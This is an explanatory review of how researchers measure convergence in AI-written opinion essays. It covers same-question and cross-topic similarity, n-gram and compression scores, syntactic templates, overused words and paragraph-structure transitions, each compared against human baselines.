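# Do AI-Written Opinion Essays All Sound and Argue Alike? Measuring Convergence Across Topics

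## What it means for generated essays to converge

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help write a lot of opinion journalism, student argument and policy comment. Convergence is the tendency of the essays they produce to resemble one another more than would be expected from a stated standard of comparison. The essays may be alike in their phrasing, structure, reasons or conclusions. Researchers measure convergence by comparing many generated essays with one another, and usually with essays that people wrote on the same questions. Here, an opinion essay is any text, of any length, that defends a position on a contested question.

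For example, the *New York Times* used to run a feature called Room for Debate, in which several invited writers gave short answers to the same question. Nine people answered the question of whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. One wanted better teaching and enforcement of hand washing. Another traced the obsession to nineteenth-century social conditions and to advertisers who exploit people's anxieties. A third pointed out that standards of hygiene differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings. One essay was about the futility of rigid suburban order, and another was about purification rituals as a search for the sacred. Two of the nine writers took a middle position, arguing for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility that social anxiety and marketing encourage.

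In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models from five companies the same question nine times each, then picked one representative argument per model. All five arguments were for a middle position.

The middle line is a reasonable answer, and may be the most sensible one. But a reader who asked all five models would have found only one idea about cleanliness, while the newspaper page contained several.

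### How a model writes, and why one essay tells so little

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the end and has the model compute new probabilities for the next word. Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The starting text is the prompt, which for an essay usually contains the question and instructions about length and tone.

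Because sampling is random, the same prompt gives a different essay nearly every time, but the essays can still make the same argument. For example, there are thousands of ways to word "moderation is best".

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, developers train it further on example instructions paired with suitable answers. In preference training, they reward the answers that people or automatic judges prefer. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes a common form of this, in which the model learns from ranked answers. Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning that rewards correct outputs. Each stage shifts the probabilities, so any of them could reduce variety.

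Convergence is a property of a collection of essays, so it can't be detected by reading only one of them. Suppose that one model defends the middle line on cleanliness in nine runs out of ten, and another does so in two runs out of ten. Either model could easily have produced a single middle-line essay. Nine independent essays would make it easier to tell the models apart, because the first model would take the middle line in all nine about 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power), while the second would do so about once in two million attempts.

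Convergence does not show in the quality of individual essays either. *Argument Collapse* reports a test in which six automatic evaluators compared 550 pairs of essays, each made up of a human essay and a model's essay with the same main argument. Five of the six favoured the model's essay in at least 89% of debates, while the sixth, which was trained on preferences in creative writing, showed no clear preference. Because the evaluators were programs, the result is only limited evidence about human taste. Still, an editor who shared the preference for models' essays and judged submissions one at a time would fill the page with generated essays and have no reason to notice that they all made the same point.

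The same difference between individual texts and the set appears in other kinds of writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser gave story writers access to ideas from a model. The stories improved individually but became more alike as a group. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas to the set than each additional essay from GPT-4.

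### Which essays to compare

What it means for essays to resemble each other depends on which essays are compared, and most importantly on whether they answer the same question. *Same-question convergence* means that essays answering one question resemble each other more than those in a stated reference set do. *Cross-topic convergence* means that essays answering different questions share wording, structure, reasons or kinds of conclusion. The cleanliness case is an example of same-question convergence. Showing that a model's essay on cleanliness also resembles its essay on tax would take much more evidence.

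People easily confuse the two claims, so the invented table below shows how one can be true while the other is completely false. Two imaginary models each write two essays on each of three local questions, and the cells give the main reason in each essay.

| Question | Model A: reasons in its two essays | Model B: reasons in its two essays |
|---|---|---|
| Should the town ban leaf blowers? | Noise ruins sleep / Noise ruins sleep | The poor bear the cost / Nobody could enforce it |
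| Should the library charge late fines? | Fines stop children borrowing / Fines stop children borrowing | Nobody could enforce it / The poor bear the cost |
| Should the town limit holiday lets? | Holiday lets raise rents / Holiday lets raise rents | The poor bear the cost / Nobody could enforce it |
| Same-question pairs with the same reason | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Different-question pairs with the same reason | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

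Six essays make fifteen pairs, three on the same question and twelve on different questions. Model A gives the same reason both times it answers a question, but a different reason for each question. Model B never gives the same reason twice on one question, but it uses only two reasons across all six essays. A researcher who tested both models only on leaf blowers would call A monotonous and B varied, while someone who read a weekly column by each, on a new subject every week, would conclude the opposite.

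So a high score for same-question similarity, however high, leaves cross-topic convergence entirely open. The inference fails in the other direction too.

The two kinds of resemblance also call for different explanations. Essays on the same question can be alike because the question supplies the subject, much of the vocabulary and perhaps only a few defensible answers. If nine essays on hand washing all mention disease, the topic is enough to explain it. Leaf blowers and library fines have much less in common, so if essays on both give the same reason, the writer's habits are a more likely explanation. Even so, any two English essays share something. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that homogeneity is a comparative property, so a similarity score needs a reference level before it counts as evidence.

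The next choice is whether to compare essays from one model or from several. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, separates repetition within a model, where one model fails to give varied outputs, from homogeneity between models, where different models produce similar ones. A newspaper whose contributors use five different chatbots still gets five views if each model repeats itself but differs from the others, but changing chatbots adds very little variety if the models also agree with each other. The cleanliness case concerns agreement between models, and Kim and colleagues reserve the term "argument collapse" for this kind of convergence.

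A human baseline is a set of human texts written for the same task and measured in the same way as the generated ones. Without it, a finding that half of a model's essays share an argument is hard to interpret, because half of the human essays might share one too. Plenty of real writing fits neither category because people write it with a model's help. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* and *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* both discuss an experiment by Padmakumar and He, which compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone with essays they wrote with a model. Writing with the instruction-tuned model reduced the diversity of essays across authors. Because people helped write all of these essays, the result doesn't show how similar the essays would be if the model had written them unaided.

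### Four levels at which essays can be alike

At the most literal level, essays can converge in wording, sharing a stock phrase, a favourite opening, or a sentence pattern filled with different nouns. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) calls variety in vocabulary and word choice lexical dispersion, and distinguishes it from semantic dispersion, which is variety in meaning. Researchers estimate lexical dispersion from short runs of consecutive words.

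An essay's structure is the order and function of its parts. One essay might open with its thesis, support it for two paragraphs, concede a point to the other side and close with a proposal. Another might tell a story for most of its length and make its claim only at the end. Essays on unrelated subjects can share a structure without sharing any distinctive phrases, so structure is an obvious place to look for convergence across topics.

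An essay's main argument is the overall claim it defends, and its supporting arguments are the reasons and evidence it gives for that claim. Two essays can both argue that Americans overdo cleanliness but support the claim differently, one with the history of soap advertising and the other with medical research.

An essay's conclusion on a yes-or-no question is its stance, meaning the side it takes and how firmly it takes it. On open questions, one can only compare kinds of conclusion, such as a call for regulation or a recommendation of balance.

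Arguments and conclusions should be measured separately, because essays can reach different conclusions from similar arguments. *Argument Collapse* includes two generated essays on whether sport should allow doping, and they reach opposite answers from nearly the same observation. The essay in favour complains that the present testing regime helps wealthy athletes and nations, who can afford masking agents and designer drugs. The essay against warns that legal doping would help wealthy athletes and nations, who can afford better drugs. Counting only the stances would show that the essays disagree but miss that they repeat a supporting argument.

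Evidence of convergence at one level can be mistaken for evidence at another. For a debate on Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, Kim and colleagues print a representative main argument for each of the five models. All five sentences begin with "While", to the effect that while the influx of technical talent modernises government services, it threatens democratic accountability. The cleanliness argument has the same form. But the researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, condense each essay into one sentence, so the repeated "While", even across topics, may well reflect how Gemini summarises a balanced essay. The agreement in content is harder to attribute to the summaries, but any conclusion about wording would require checking the essays themselves.

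### A collection with people in it

Most of these comparisons need several people and several models to answer each of many questions. *Argument Collapse* uses a collection built that way.

Its human essays come from Room for Debate and *Boston Review*, a magazine of politics and ideas. Room for Debate supplied 1,039 essays from 195 debates, with a median length of 352 words. The researchers chose debates with at least three responses, aiming for a broad range of topics and a nearly even split between debates with two clear sides (97) and open-ended ones (98). *Boston Review* supplied 448 replies from 61 forums, where several writers respond to a lead essay. The replies have a median length of 1,150 words. The longer form matters because a short comment leaves little room for more than one idea, so convergence found only in 350-word pieces might be an effect of the format.

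Room for Debate closed in 2018, so its essays predate ChatGPT by years. Some *Boston Review* contributors could have had a model's help, because the latest of its forums in the collection date from 2025 and 2026.

There are 23,381 generated essays, 16,661 for the *Times* debates and 6,720 for the *Boston Review* forums. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7 wrote them without access to web search. Each model wrote under three conditions.

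In the plainest condition, which the researchers call "vanilla", the model received the debate question and no guidance about what to think. For the *Times* debates, it wrote one essay for each human writer, in separate runs so that no essay could influence the next. This condition can fairly be called "question only", although the prompt also included instructions to write a public-facing essay of around 350 words, grounded in evidence and reasoning, as if on the date of the original debate and without arguing from later events. Every model got the same instructions, which may explain some of the resemblance between their essays, especially in form.

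In the "diversified" condition, the prompt asked the model to write a whole set of essays in a single response, varying the stance, central claim, supporting arguments and flow as much as possible. It also told the model to think of the range that a group of human writers would produce. Because a model generates each word based on everything it has already written, it could make the later essays differ from the earlier ones. Asking a chatbot for ten different angles on a subject is roughly the same approach.

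In the "position-guided" condition, the model wrote from the perspective of one human contributor, given that person's main argument, a short biography and a description of the tone. The researchers anonymised the biographies to make the model less likely to recall the actual author. Because the prompt supplies the main argument, agreement on it is not evidence of convergence. The supporting arguments are more informative, since they show whether a model that has been told what a writer believes, and roughly who the writer is, also produces the variety of reasons that such writers give.

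Models running in 2026 may know about events that had not yet happened when people wrote the essays they are compared with. If a debate depended on how some negotiation would end, and all five models had learned the outcome in training, they would agree for reasons unrelated to a narrow range of ideas. Kim and colleagues therefore filtered out questions with fast-changing answers. They had two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, imagine one thoughtful person answering each question today and again later, and judge whether the answer would differ in substance. They excluded a debate if either model judged that the answer would change this much within about a year. Questions that mentioned a recent event were kept if neither model expected the answer to change that soon.

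The filter can't remove the gap entirely. Even if a debate about social media concerns a lasting question, a model trained on text from another decade may interpret it differently. I doubt that instructing a model to ignore later events removes their influence on its essays.

The human baseline has its own bias. Room for Debate invited its contributors and *Boston Review* commissioned its replies, and editors planning a debate have good reason to choose people who disagree. Nine such writers probably differ more from one another than nine people chosen at random, so part of any gap between them and the models may come from how the editors selected them.

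The choice of representatives also widens the measured gap. For each model, Kim and colleagues took the most central essay from the largest group of essays that made the same argument. This is a sensible way to summarize what the model usually writes, but it discards the model's less usual answers while keeping every human essay. Five typical answers will tend to agree more than five picked at random. In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of human main arguments had no close match among the other human essays, compared with 3.4% for the models' representatives. That difference is so large that neither bias seems likely to explain all of it, but both are reasons to treat its exact size as approximate.

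The collection covers many topics, but Kim and colleagues compared arguments only within each debate. They never compared a reason from the cleanliness essays with one from the Silicon Valley essays, for example, so their figures for arguments measure convergence among essays that answer the same question. For structure, they pooled the paragraphs from all the debates in each corpus, so those results describe habits that persist across topics.

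## Repeated phrases and sentence patterns

Cross-topic convergence is easiest to look for in wording, because a program can count words without interpreting them. The basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. "At the end of the" is a five-gram that contains two four-grams, "at the end of" and "the end of the". When essays on unrelated subjects share a run of six words, the phrase is either a habit of the writer or common in English generally, and most of the work in this kind of measurement is telling the two apart.

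Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, measured repeated phrases in the output of three summarising systems. They treated a summary as repetitive if it shared a run of at least four words with the summary of another text. By that standard, 96% of the summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles by one system, BART, were repetitive, compared with 69% of the human summaries. For scientific papers the figure was 99% for people and for all three systems, so the measure couldn't distinguish them. Some repeated phrases clearly came from the systems. A version of BART trained on scientific papers put "this paper reports the results of an investigation" into 143 of 11,490 news summaries, including one about the killing of a schoolgirl. These systems are obsolete and summaries aren't opinion essays, but measuring convergence across topics also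 requires comparing outputs for different inputs, with human texts on the same inputs as a baseline.

### What the common scores count, and what length does to them

Researchers usually reduce such counts to one score for a collection. The simplest pairwise score is n-gram overlap, the share of one essay's n-grams that also occur in another. Self-BLEU is more elaborate and builds on BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how many of its runs of one to four words also appear in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. Self-BLEU instead compares each text with the others in the collection and averages the results, so a high value means a lot of repetition.

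Other scores treat the collection as one long text. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. The sentence "the more we tax the more we lose" has eight words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.625. N-gram diversity adds up distinct-n for runs of one, two, three and four words, so its maximum is 4. The compression ratio uses gzip, a common file compression program that replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. The ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so it rises with repetition.

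The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) measures how varied the words are within a single text. A program reads the text from the start and tracks the ratio of different words to all words. Whenever the ratio drops to 0.72, the program ends the stretch and restarts the count. MTLD is the average length of a stretch, so a score of 100 means the writer uses about 100 words, on average, before repetition lowers the ratio to 0.72.

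Length distorts most of these scores. A writer can use "the" for the first time only once, so distinct-n falls as a text gets longer even if the writer's habits stay the same. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this by comparing the number of distinct tokens with the number expected at that length. The size of the problem is clear from scores that *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports for 500 news stories:

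| Texts | Average length in words | Compression ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.615 | 2.637 | 0.003 |
| First three sentences of the same articles | 76 | 2.369 | 3.041 | 0 |
| Human summaries | 52 | 2.277 | 3.164 | 0 |
| GPT-4's summaries | 55 | 2.361 | 3.124 | 0.001 |

The first two rows contain the same journalists' writing about the same events. Cutting the articles to three sentences lowers the compression ratio by about 0.25, whereas the GPT-4 and human summaries, which are nearly equal in length, differ by 0.08. Comparing long generated essays with short human ones without controlling for length could therefore show convergence that is entirely due to length. Self-BLEU depends much less on length, but here it is so close to zero for every source that it is hard to interpret.

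A crude way to control for length is to cut every text to the length of the shortest. When *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* did this, the models' summaries were less diverse than the human ones by both compression ratio and Self-BLEU. But adding a new source with shorter texts means recomputing every score. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead sorted 800,000 generated stories by word count and ranked each story's diversity only against others of its length.

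MTLD depends less on length, though very short texts give it too few stretches to average. The larger danger is that people can misread what its scores mean. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) computed it for 18 recent models writing emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. The models scored higher than the human texts in all 72 comparisons. The fairest comparison is for email, where the texts are similar in length. The human emails averaged 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8. The human texts in the essay category were old blog posts, which are a poor match for opinion essays. But *ArguGPT* (2023), an older study of argumentative essays, also found higher scores for AI text on an index of how advanced the vocabulary is. GPT-3.5 scored 0.23, and the human writers averaged 0.19.

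Models don't seem to have a poor vocabulary, at least compared with these texts. But their essays could still converge, because a model that wrote the same richly worded essay a hundred times would have a high MTLD every time. Mistral Large comes fairly close to this in *SlopBench*. Its MTLD is middling, but its score for repeated openings is by far the highest, at 91.2, while the median model scored 48.7. A score of 0 means that a model's ten answers to a prompt all begin with different words, and 100 means that they all begin with the same five words. The scale compares answers to a single prompt, so it measures same-question convergence.

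The other scores don't separate same-question repetition from cross-topic repetition, so researchers have to do it themselves. This is easy with pairwise scores, because they can keep only the pairs that answer different questions. A collection of 1,000 essays, ten on each of 100 questions, has 499,500 pairs, and only 4,500 of them share a question. The two kinds of repetition are harder to separate in the compression ratio, because gzip looks for repeats only in the preceding 32 kilobytes, or about fifteen essays of 350 words. If the essays are grouped by question in the file, the ratio will mostly reflect repetition among answers to the same question, and shuffling them can change the result.

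### Counting topics instead of occurrences

A single score also can't show which phrases are responsible. Listing the most frequent phrases helps, but total counts can be misleading because they don't show how many texts contain a phrase. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of generated English and Czech texts, found a strikingly frequent Czech sequence that repeats the word for "against" four times, but it came from one text in which a Gemini model had got stuck. *Antislop* (2025) reports that a small Mistral model wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 creative-writing prompts. The phrase might have appeared about once per story or many times in a few stories.

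Counting the texts that contain a phrase removes this ambiguity. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) did this for summaries of medical evidence and found some seven-word sequences in up to 70% of a system's summaries. But when there are several essays per question, a phrase can still look widespread because every essay on one question uses it. Counting the topics in which a phrase occurs at least once is therefore a better measure of convergence across topics.

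Researchers have to mask each topic's own vocabulary before counting repeated phrases. One way is to list the words in each question, add the words that are much more frequent in essays on that question than in the rest of the collection, and replace every run of listed words with a blank. They must apply the same list to the human essays. Masking keeps essays on three different school questions from matching just because they all contain "public school students". It also reveals sentence frames that ordinary n-grams would miss. For example, "the debate over leaf blowers is really about trust" and "the debate over nuclear power is really about trust" both become "the debate over ___ is really about trust". Too much masking creates false matches, since "the ___ of the ___" fits almost any English text, so researchers should require each match to contain several unmasked words.

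Suppose a researcher has ten essays by one model and ten by human writers on each of 100 topics, all cut to 350 words. The figures below are invented.

| Phrase | Model: occurrences | Model: topics | People: occurrences | People: topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a tax on sugary drinks" (before masking) | 160 | 1 | 140 | 1 |
| "let me be clear" | 120 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| "when it comes to" | 210 | 88 | 190 | 85 |
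| "the real question is not whether" | 131 | 72 | 10 | 10 |

Of the four phrases, only the last is evidence of cross-topic convergence, because it appears in 72 of the model's topics and 10 of the human ones. The other three look like habits of the model only when counted by occurrences. The phrase about sugary drinks comes from the question, and masking removes it. "Let me be clear" recurs within essays on just four topics. "When it comes to" appears throughout the collection, but people use it just as widely, so it is a common English phrase rather than a habit of the model.

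Those counts depend on the number of essays per topic. If a phrase appears in 12% of the model's essays, scattered at random, the chance that all ten essays on a topic lack it is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28%, so it will appear in roughly 72 of 100 topics. A phrase in 1% of essays will appear in about 10. A fair comparison between the model and human writers therefore needs the same number of essays per topic from each. With ten generated essays per topic but only one human essay, a phrase that both sources used in 5% of their essays would appear in about 40 of the model's topics and 5 of the human ones.

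A search through tens of thousands of phrases for the biggest gaps between human and generated essays will turn up some by chance, so it is safer to pick the phrases using 50 topics and count them in the other 50. A thousand human essays may also have a thousand authors, while all the generated ones come from the same source. That comparison suits a newspaper that wants to know what would happen if a model replaced its contributors. But most columnists have pet phrases too, so testing whether a model repeats itself more than a person does would require columnists who have each written on dozens of subjects.

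### Syntactic templates

Two sentences can follow the same pattern without sharing any phrase. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for finding such patterns. One of its examples pairs "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" with "a humorous insight into the perceived class". The two phrases share only the word "a", but both follow the order determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

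A program called a tagger first replaces each word with a label for its part of speech, drawn from a standard set of 36 tags. A second program then searches all the texts from one source for recurring sequences of tags. A syntactic template is any sequence that occurs at least a chosen number of times in the collection. In practice, Shaib and colleagues looked at sequences of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most frequent. For the film summaries, the rarest of those 100 appeared four times. Tagging removes the topic words, so they don't need to be masked separately.

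They computed three measures from the tags:

- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- Templates per token is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words in a text.
- The compression ratio of the part-of-speech sequences is the gzip ratio described above, applied to tags instead of words.

The template rate gives the most striking results. Shaib and colleagues had nine models summarise sets of film reviews, and on average 95% of the summaries contained a template six tags long, compared with 46% of human-written summaries of the same films. For news articles, the rates averaged about 90% for the models and 36% for humans. For reviews of medical evidence, where human authors follow strict guidelines, the rates were 88% for the models and 83% for humans.

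But the models also wrote much longer texts, which have more chances to contain a template. OLMo-7B, whose developers published its training data, averaged 194 words per film summary, while people averaged 25. Per token, OLMo and GPT-4o both produced 0.041 templates, almost the same as the human rate of 0.040. Other models had higher rates, with Llama-3-70B reaching 0.151. In news, the models' rates were roughly two to three times the human rate, but in medical reviews, seven of the nine models were below it.

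The compression ratios are stronger evidence. Longer texts should compress more, so the source documents, all written by people, should look the most repetitive. The film reviews averaged 668 words per film, more than three times the length of any model's summaries, yet their tag sequences had a ratio of 5.82, while the models' ranged from 6.11 to 6.87. For the news articles and the medical studies, too, every model's tags compressed more than those of the much longer human texts. The human documents differ in genre from the summaries, so this comparison is imperfect too, but length can't explain the models' higher ratios because it works in the opposite direction.

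Shaib and colleagues found that letting OLMo choose its words more freely barely changed how often its film summaries contained templates. They tried temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95 (a higher temperature gives unlikely words a better chance) and several values of a related setting that excludes the least likely words. The template rate stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%. A rate that close to 100% can't move much, but the number of templates per token barely changed either. The model seems to have put different words into the same patterns. Changing the instructions had only slightly more effect. Across seven wordings, one of which asked the model to "be creative", no model's template rate varied by more than nine percentage points. Larger models didn't reliably use fewer templates.

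The kind of task had a bigger effect. Cosmopedia is a collection of textbook passages, blog posts, stories and how-to articles that the model Mixtral wrote from instructions. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the same instructions, and 99.1% of the resulting texts contained a template. When OLMo instead continued 100-token extracts from Dolma, its own pretraining data, 82.6% did. The texts written from instructions were also longer, averaging 768 words against 483, and the gap is smaller when measured in templates per token (0.014 against 0.012). Developers train other models on texts like Cosmopedia's, so even a small excess of stock patterns may affect those models.

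Shaib and colleagues also asked where the templates come from. According to their abstract, 76% of the templates in model-generated text also occur in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-authored text. But the body of the paper gives 75% for OLMo's templates and 34% for randomly chosen tag sequences that were not templates, so the lower figure doesn't seem to describe human templates. A human comparison matters because the search covered only the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a sample of the pretraining data. Templates are frequent by definition, and sequences that are common in one large body of English are likely to be common in another, so the search might well have found 75% of the templates in a 1990 newspaper too.

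OLMo's developers saved copies of the model throughout pretraining. The first copy, saved after four billion tokens, was already much better at predicting the words in template passages than those in other passages. Its perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, was about 200 for templates and 500 for the rest. So the model had picked up the patterns long before fine-tuning, though fine-tuning may still have changed how often it used them.

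In the last experiment, Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the beginnings of passages that occur often in its training data. It continued 5.3% of them word for word and 6.4% with the same sequence of tags. In some of the additional cases, OLMo changed the numbers or substituted synonyms, such as "timid, recursive" for "shy, redundant".

### Newer measurements of grammar

None of those texts were opinion essays, and the models are from 2023 and 2024, which makes them very old. Later work applied the method to creative writing and exposed a weakness. An eight-tag template contains two seven-tag sequences, so longer templates should never appear in more texts than shorter ones. Yet in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), the template rate for generated stories rose from 23.3% at seven tags to 46.7% at eight. The paper attributes this to keeping only the top 100 templates, which can leave out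 the shorter parts of a long pattern. Counting every tag sequence that occurs in at least a set number of topics would avoid the problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines "template rate" differently, as the share of a single text's tokens that belong to patterns repeated within that text, so its figures can't be compared with those of Shaib and colleagues.

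Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, use a better baseline than most studies. They counted 67 grammatical features in texts of about 400 tokens and measured the distance between the feature profiles of human and generated collections. As a baseline, they repeatedly drew two separate samples from the human texts and measured the distance between those. All seven open models they tested were further from the human texts than the human samples were from one another, in conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news. This shows that the models write differently from people, but it doesn't establish convergence, because a model could have an inhuman style and still vary it a great deal.

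*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human authors differed more from each other in grammar than they did from LLaMA 65B, an old model that wrote like an average journalist. A newspaper full of the model's articles would lack the grammatical variation found among its human staff.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports how often essays use each part of speech, but it doesn't report templates. Compared with essays people wrote themselves, essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. The paper attributes the drop in pronouns to the loss of first-person arguments from experience. If every writer stops using the first person, their essays become more alike in at least that respect.

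### Recurrent word sequences in argumentative essays

The corpus linguists Kevin Jiang and Ken Hyland have studied the genre most directly. Their *Does ChatGPT argue like students?* (2024) compared frequently recurring three-word sequences, called bundles, in argumentative essays by British students and by ChatGPT. Hyland's *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* (2026) summarises this and four related studies, all of which use the same 145 student essays and 145 generated ones.

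ChatGPT used fewer bundles than the students did. Its bundles also had a higher ratio of different bundles to total uses, which Jiang and Hyland take as a sign that they are "more rigid and formulaic". This inference is puzzling, because a higher ratio seems to mean that each bundle recurs less. Their finding that the types of bundle differed is easier to accept. ChatGPT preferred bundles built on nouns and prepositions, such as "the role of", while the students used more clauses that convey a judgment. Hyland's example of such a clause is "it is important to note", which many readers would now consider typical of chatbots.

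The design makes it hard to judge convergence across topics. The essays cover only a few subjects, including transport, boxing, the lottery and Britain's relationship with the EU, and one subject alone can make a sequence frequent. The sample prompt is also a request for sixteen essays on transport at once. Hyland describes the essays as independently generated, but if ChatGPT wrote them in one response, it could have avoided repeating itself.

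The other studies in the series found that ChatGPT rarely asked the reader a question and almost never made a personal aside, while the students often did both. Counting repeated phrases would not detect this similarity between ChatGPT's essays, because it lies in what they leave out.

### Overused words

The best-known signs of generated text are single words such as "delve", but *SlopBench* suggests that lists of these words go out of date quickly. In all four of its categories, including essays, the median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than the human writers did. The em dash was the only marker with a large gap in every category. Models used it 1.5 to 16.5 times per 1,000 words, depending on the model, while the human texts had almost none. However, the human texts include old tweets and office emails, whose writers seldom typed em dashes.

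Longer phrases may be more revealing. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, "testament to" appears 222 times per million words of generated English and 7 times per million in a comparable human collection. The phrase is concentrated in instruction-tuned models from several companies and is rare or absent in models that have only been pretrained. For fiction, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the most common Spanish phrase for turning a story in a new direction appeared in the output of all 20 models tested. This measure counts the models that use a phrase rather than the topics in which it appears.

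*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) avoids the problem of topic vocabulary without masking anything. It compares how a model and a journalist continue the same sentence. Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences per language from news published in 2020 and 2021, cut each one in half, and had GPT-4.1-mini complete it. For each word, he computed the share of continuations that contain it within the first twelve tokens, then took the logarithm of the model's share divided by the human share. He added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when people never used a word.

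In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's and none of the human ones. Verbs meaning emphasize or highlight were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns for importance or priority in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. A preference that appears across so many news stories and languages is a good candidate for cross-topic convergence in wording, though half a sentence of news is very different from an opinion essay. The preferences also vary between models. When Juzek compared English rankings of overused words, GPT-4.1-mini's ranking correlated strongly with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku (0.85) and much less with that of Google's Gemini (0.46).

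Juzek then looked at what journalists published. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, each language's 20 most overused words became 15.1% more common on average, while a set of words that the model and people had used equally often became 4.5% less common. The increase occurred in 26 of the 34 languages. The cause is uncertain because journalists may have written some of the later articles with a model's help, some may have picked up the words from reading, and the mix of news sites in the data changed over the years. Whatever the cause, human texts from after 2022 make a riskier baseline because they may already contain some of the vocabulary that a researcher wants to attribute to models, which would make the models look more human than they are.

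## Repeated essay structure

Researchers compare the organisation of essays on different subjects by recording each paragraph's function rather than its topic. Kim and colleagues did this for the newspaper and magazine essays in their study.

### Labelling paragraphs by what they do

Gemini 3 Flash read each essay and gave every paragraph one or two of eight roles. The thesis is the paragraph that first states the essay's central position, so an essay has at most one. Support gives reasons, examples or a diagnosis of the problem. A counterclaim sets out an opposing view without answering it, a rebuttal answers such a view, and a concession grants that it has some force. Reframing replaces the question with a better one. An implication draws consequences from earlier claims, and a proposal says what somebody should do.

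In a separate pass, Gemini labeled how each paragraph is written, using one of four modes: argumentation (reasoning from claim to claim), exposition (explaining facts), narration (recounting events) or description (depicting a person, place or situation). A paragraph's role doesn't determine its mode, since a writer can support a thesis by telling a story.

Kim and colleagues divided each essay into eight equal stretches and measured how common each label was in each stretch, so that short and long essays could be compared. They also counted transitions, meaning how often a paragraph with one role directly followed a paragraph with another. Two invented essays show how the counting works.

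| Paragraph | Should the city keep its fireworks display? | Should schools teach handwriting? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thesis: the display does more harm than good | Thesis: schools gave up handwriting too soon |
| 2 | Support: the noise terrifies animals | Support: pupils remember what they write by hand |
| 3 | Support: the smoke lingers for days | Concession: typing is faster |
| 4 | Concession: the crowds love it | Support: many children can't read old letters |
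| 5 | Support: people get burned every year | Support: pencils are cheap |
| 6 | Proposal: hire drones instead | Proposal: set aside ten minutes a day |

Each essay has five transitions. Together they give this table:

| Role of a paragraph | Next is support | Next is concession | Next is proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Support | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concession | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Six transitions start from a support paragraph and two of them lead to a proposal, so the rate is 33%. Each percentage below is likewise a share of the transitions that start from a given role, not of all transitions. The two essays have the same transition counts even though the concession comes fourth in one and third in the other. Transition counts therefore don't capture the full paragraph order, which is one reason to record positions as well.

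### Models reach the proposal sooner

The model figures here come from essays written with only the debate question and the basic instructions.

| Transition | *Times*: people | *Times*: models | *Boston Review*: people | *Boston Review*: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support to support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Support to proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| Rebuttal to proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
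| Concession to proposal | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Rebuttal to rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |

In both collections, the models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal more than twice as often as people did, and with another supporting paragraph less often. They were also more likely to open with the thesis and end with a proposal.

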